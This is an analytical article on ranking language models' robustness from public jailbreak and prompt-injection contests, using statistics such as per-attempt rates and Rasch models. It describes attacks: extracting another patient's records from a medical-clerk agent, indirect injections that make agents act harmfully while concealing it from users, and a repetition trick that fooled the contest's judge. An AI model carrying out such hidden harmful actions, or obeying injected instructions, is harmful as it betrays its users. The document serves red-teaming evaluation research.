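One success gives only a rough idea of the average time needed. If successes occur at random, the 95% interval for that average runs from about 660 hours to about 146,000. Even the low end is more than 90 times the seven hours that the UK institute's expert needed to break a well-defended system. Much of that difference is probably due to skill, since most members of the public don't break AI models professionally. The trial is good evidence that an ordinary enthusiast would struggle, but it provides little evidence about how long an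 expert would take.

In this case, E in the discovery formula is large and the chance of finding each weakness is tiny. Anthropic's trial and the system that the institute's expert broke in ten minutes each add one universal jailbreak to the public record. In a list of jailbreaks, the two would look equally secure, and a model that nobody had tried to break would look better than both.

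## Open competitions that hide the model's name

Equal-effort tests mostly rely on fixed attacks or a few experts. A public competition can have hundreds of people attack the same models. They can invent attacks and adapt them to the models' replies, and the organiser's software logs their failures as well as their successes. If the organiser also hides the models' names, nobody can pick a target because it is famous.

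Public contests go back at least to the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. Gray Swan, the company behind the Frontier Hazard Tracker, runs the largest contests that hide the model's name. It held its first in September 2024. *Announcing the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship* promised a "double-blind" ranking of 25 anonymised models, shown to each participant in a random order. Gray Swan (2024) counted 631 participants and 100,000 attempts.

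### 1.8 million attempts on 22 models

Gray Swan's contest in March and April 2025 was much bigger. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models acting as AI agents in 44 scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk, and participants had to make it reveal another patient's records. Each model had a code name, such as Polaris or Capella, until the contest ended. Gray Swan (2025) then published the results but kept seven models anonymous at their developers' request, so their failures can't be added to any named model's record.

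The table gives six of the 22 results. An attempt is one chat with a model.

| Model | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% |
| OpenAI o3 (added late) | 13,958 | 349 | 2.50% |
| Grok 2 | 83,715 | 3,470 | 4.15% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |

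The row for o3 shows how attention bias can arise even in a contest that hides the models' names. Participants broke o3 about a fifth as many times as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only because they had little time to attack it. Their success rate per attempt was 1.7 times as high against o3.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper about the contest, warns that even that rate may be inflated because o3 was added late. By then participants had presumably learned which attacks worked, and their earlier failed attempts had lowered the rates for the models that were there from the start.

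The most-attacked model in the contest drew about twice as many attempts as the least-attacked, not counting o3 and another model that were both added late. On FlowGPT in 2023, where users chose a model by name, GPT-3.5 had more than 30 times as many jailbreak prompts as GPT-4. Prompts and attempts are different units, but attention was clearly much more even in the contest. Hiding the names probably helped, although the prize rules also encouraged people to spread their attempts across models.

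### How the prize rules directed attackers

The contest had $171,800 in prizes. According to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, $86,000 went to the people with the most successes, and another $45,000 was to be split equally per success. These rules seem to favour attacking models that are easier to break. A success took an average of 68 attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning and 15 on Llama 3.3 70B, so an attempt on the Llama model was worth over four times as much on average.

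Each participant could score only once per scenario on each model. Someone who had broken Llama in all 44 scenarios could earn more only by attacking other models. This is probably why robust models attracted more attempts. Excluding the two models that arrived late, the ten models with the lowest success rates averaged about 101,000 attempts each, and the other ten averaged about 74,000. A count of successes therefore understates the difference in robustness between models. Participants had three times as many successes against Llama 3.3 as against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, but their success rate was 4.4 times as high.

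The five leading participants all finished with exactly 924 successes, and speed broke the tie. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably broken 21 models in every scenario and reached the maximum score. If so, only the number of attempts they needed, and not their totals, could show which models were harder for them.

Another $25,800 was for first breaks, with $300 for the first person to break a given model in all of a week's new scenarios, so every model had its own bounty, including the hardest. Other contests have also rewarded breaking hard targets. The 2024 championship offered $1,000 for each of the first 20 models broken and $2,000 for each of the last five. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports that teams earned bonus points for solving levels early and for solving levels that few others could. Such rules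 are a sensible way to get hard targets tested, but they may also attract the best attackers to those targets and so raise success rates there.

Prizes can also reward people for fooling the judge instead of the model. In one 2025 scenario, participants had to make an agent speak French against its instructions. One participant asked for 100 repetitions of "week-end", a word that French shares with English, and the automated judge accepted the result. The paper describes several such cases but doesn't estimate how common they were. They would distort the ranking if some models complied with harmless tricks more often than others.

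### A separate set of names for each participant

A later Gray Swan contest concerned indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent carries them out. The victim is the agent's user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually seeking forbidden help. A model that resists one kind of attack may not resist the other.

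Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios for a share of $40,000. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its reply to the user.

In 2025, everyone apparently saw the same code names, so a participant could have told others that Capella was easy. This time, each participant saw a different, random set of names. The interface listed the models alphabetically by these names and started on the first, so the default model was also random. Dziemian and colleagues introduced this design to reduce selection bias.

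The researchers also separated chats from submissions. A participant could try an attack privately, see how the agent responded, and submit it for a verdict only if it looked promising. After removing exact duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, a success rate of 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission.

The choice of denominator matters because participants decide what to submit. Someone who submits only near-certain successes could have a 90% success rate after hundreds of unsubmitted failures. Dziemian and colleagues sensibly divided by chats when they compared models. The paper on the 2025 contest gives an overall rate of 12.7% in one table, but successes per chat come to about 3.5%, so that table probably uses a narrower denominator. Comparing 12.7% for 2025 with 3.2% for 2026 would wrongly suggest that agents had become four times as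 safe.

### Who attacked which model in 2026

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Gemini in every scenario but broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 that counted towards the results. The other Claude models and the GPT models also resisted attacks well.

Gemini received about 19,600 attempts and Opus about 12,000. This reverses the 2025 pattern, in which more robust models drew more attempts. The published rates imply roughly 1,670 successes on Gemini and 60 on Opus, or 28 times as many on Gemini, though the success rate was only 17 times as high. Counting successes alone would therefore have exaggerated the gap between models in 2026, whereas it understated the gap in 2025. Hiding the models' names doesn't guarantee that they will receive equal attention, or that any imbalance will be in a predictable direction.

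Dziemian and colleagues argue that the differences in success rate come from the models, not from uneven attention. Most models faced 130 to 160 different people, and the number of people was not clearly related to the success rate. Successes on each model also rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of a plateau. The search was therefore still in the early stage of the discovery formula, where dividing successes by attempts gives a fair comparison.

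This is good evidence that the gap between Gemini and Opus is real, but it doesn't settle its size. The 50 most active participants, about a tenth of the total, produced around 88% of the activity. Even if two models were each attacked by 150 people, they could have received very different amounts of expert attention. The researchers acknowledge that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence.

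One person's discovery could also affect many results. The most successful template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes, and all 63 of its recorded successes came from a single user. If that user had tried it on a tenth model, the attack success rate for that model might have gone up too.

As a partial check, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on every model. Opus was again the most robust, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding, but Gemini was no longer the weakest. The attacks worked on it 45% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Some of Gemini's poor contest result may therefore reflect who attacked it, and how. But the replay has the usual bias, because 344 of the attacks had originally succeeded on Gemini and only 44 on Opus.

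The models' settings also differed. The organisers turned reasoning off for most models, but it stayed on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They also asked developers to switch off extra filters, so the results describe the models alone, not the protected products that customers use.

### Recognising a model without its name

An experienced user might recognise Claude or Grok from its style within a few messages. Under the 2025 rules, trying to identify a model could lead to disqualification, and the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile phone industry's trade body, GSMA, has a similar rule. Such rules may stop people from asking a model who made it, but they can't prevent anyone from recognising its style.

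In 2026, the organisers left three models out of the eight scenarios in which agents operated a computer from screenshots, because those models couldn't process images. Anyone who noticed which models were missing could have used that as another clue to their identities.

Neither paper measures how often participants recognised a model. Organisers could find out by asking participants to guess the names afterwards. With 13 models, random guesses would be right about 8% of the time, so a much higher score would show that participants could recognise models even with the names hidden.

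Recognizing the hidden model matters less in a competition than it would on a forum, because the prizes don't depend on the model's fame. It could still help a specialist who has spent months attacking Claude and knows which approaches work. The success rate of attacks on Claude would then partly reflect the public attention it had received before the contest.

### Assigning targets instead of letting people choose

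Organisers can stop attackers from choosing easy targets by assigning the targets themselves. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which 127 paid attackers each received ten combinations of a system and a task. The tasks tested whether a system would keep following higher-priority instructions when an attacker told it to do something else. One system was OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, and another was a version of it trained to resist such attacks.

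| System | Attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36% |
| Version trained to resist | 52 | 12% |
| Trained version with an output monitor | 43 | 7% |

People still made more attempts on the more robust systems, because they kept trying after each failure. GPT-5-Mini looked three times as easy to break as the trained version when measured per task, and almost four times as easy when measured per attempt (1.5% against 0.4%). An organiser who assigns attackers to systems therefore still has to record how many attempts they make.

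### Correcting for unequal skill

Even a success rate per attempt can rank two models in the wrong order if better attackers concentrate on one of them. Suppose experts succeed on 10% of attempts against Model A and 20% against Model B, while novices succeed on 1% and 4%. B is weaker against both groups, but if experts prefer the harder target and make most of the attempts on A, A can have the higher overall success rate.

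| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert attempts | 800 | 100 |
| Expert successes | 80 | 20 |
| Novice attempts | 200 | 900 |
| Novice successes | 2 | 36 |
| Raw success rate | 8.2% | 5.6% |
| Rate with equal shares of experts and novices | 5.5% | 12% |

The raw rates make A look weaker. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The usual remedy is standardisation, which means calculating each group's success rate separately and then averaging the rates with the same weights for both models. With equal weights, A's rate is (10% + 1%)/2 = 5.5% and B's is (20% + 4%)/2 = 12%.

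The weights affect the size of the gap but not the order here, because B is weaker against both groups. If nine in ten attackers were novices, the rates would be 1.9% and 5.6%, and B would look three times as weak as A instead of about twice. If novices found A easier to break and experts found B easier, the order would depend on which kind of attacker the reader was worried about.

Something like this may have happened in the 2025 contest. The best participants ran out of ways to score on easy models, so a larger share of the attempts on robust models probably came from them. The true gap between Claude and Llama would then be larger than 4.4 times. Neither Gray Swan paper breaks down each model's attempts by participant skill, so this is a guess.

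Standardisation also needs a fair way to decide who is an expert. If an organiser labels people by their success rate in the same contest, someone who attacked only weak models will look skilled. Results from earlier contests would be a better basis, but newcomers have none.

### The Rasch model

The Rasch model avoids sorting people into groups by estimating every attacker's skill and every model's robustness together. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed it for tests, where a person's score depends on both the person's ability and the difficulty of the questions. For a contest, it would be

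chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−(s − r))),

where s is the attacker's skill and r is the model's robustness. If the two are equal, half of all attempts succeed. If robustness is three points higher than skill, about 5% do. Software finds the values of s and r that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. An attacker who does well against models that defeat everyone else gets a high skill score, and the model gets credit for resisting people with high scores.

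The correction matters only if people spread their attempts unevenly. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on 250 security tasks, used the Rasch model even though every agent had tried every task four times. The resulting ranking was the same as the ranking by raw score.

The method also needs some people to attack more than one model. Suppose experts attack only A, novices attack only B, and both succeed 10% of the time. A could be far more robust than B, or the experts could be no better than the novices, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations. If some people attack both models, their results can be used to compare A and B. Models can also be compared indirectly. For example, A and C are linked if one person attacks A and B and another attacks B and C.

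*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews a closely related method that statisticians use to rank tennis players. It explains that a single ranking is possible only if chains of matches connect all the players. The scores are also relative, because adding five points to everyone's score changes no prediction. Two contests with no models or attackers in common therefore can't share a scale. An organiser could solve this by including the same open-weight model in every contest, since its weights wouldn't change.

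A model that nobody breaks also has no finite robustness estimate, because a higher score always fits the data better. Likewise, a lower score always fits better for a participant who never succeeds. Analysts can add assumptions that keep the scores finite, but those assumptions would largely determine the result for a model that few people attacked.

### When one score per model is too simple

The Rasch model assumes that the ratio between the odds of success on two AI models is the same for every attacker, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The worked example doesn't quite fit this assumption, because experts' odds are 2.25 times as high on B as on A, while novices' odds are about four times as high. But novices succeeded only twice on A, so chance could easily explain the difference.

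A more serious failure occurs when different attackers find different models easy to break. Someone good at role-play might break only model A, while someone good at hiding requests in code might break only model B. A single score for each model can't describe that. Fang and colleagues compare such cases to rock-paper-scissors, where no choice is the strongest.

The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. In the 2026 contest, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. This is roughly the pattern to expect if attacks differ mainly in strength and models in robustness. But attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time in scenarios where agents operated a computer and 8.9% of the time where they used other tools, even though the tool scenarios were easier to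 attack across all models combined. Someone who specialised in computer scenarios would therefore get an unusually bad impression of Gemini.

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested for such differences by placing malicious instructions either in the data an agent received from a tool or in the tool's description. The statistical fit was far better when the analysis allowed the more vulnerable location to differ between models, and some pairs of models swapped ranks depending on where the instructions were. An accurate ranking for those attacks would need at least two scores per model.

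### Has anyone used it on jailbreaks?

Researchers have applied the Rasch model to jailbreaks, with prompts in place of attackers. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used it to predict a model's overall attack success rate from its answers to a few prompts. The researchers repeatedly fitted the method to 50 of 79 models and tested it on the other 29. With five prompts, the predictions were off by an average of 12.5 percentage points. That is accurate enough to help decide which models to examine first, but too imprecise to separate models with similar attack success rates.

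*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) improved on this by sending each prompt to each model several times. One unexpected success could be luck, but if a supposedly weak prompt keeps breaking a robust model, the Rasch model doesn't fit the data.

Other researchers have used AI systems as attackers. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) predicted the success rate for each pair of attacker and target from the difference between their scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test. This resembles the Rasch model's s − r but uses general ability in place of robustness. Gray Swan found that ability was a poor guide to robustness, so the predictions could be misleading when two targets have similar scores but very different safeguards.

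Nobody appears to have published a Rasch analysis of human contestants. The nearest precedent is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), which analysed nearly 39,000 attacks by paid workers and estimated how effective each person was. A Rasch analysis needs only a record of who attacked which model, in which scenario and with what result, and the platform behind the Gray Swan contests presumably kept one. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received the full data from the 2026 contest, so either could probably calculate how much of the 17-fold gap between Gemini and Opus remains after adjusting for skill.
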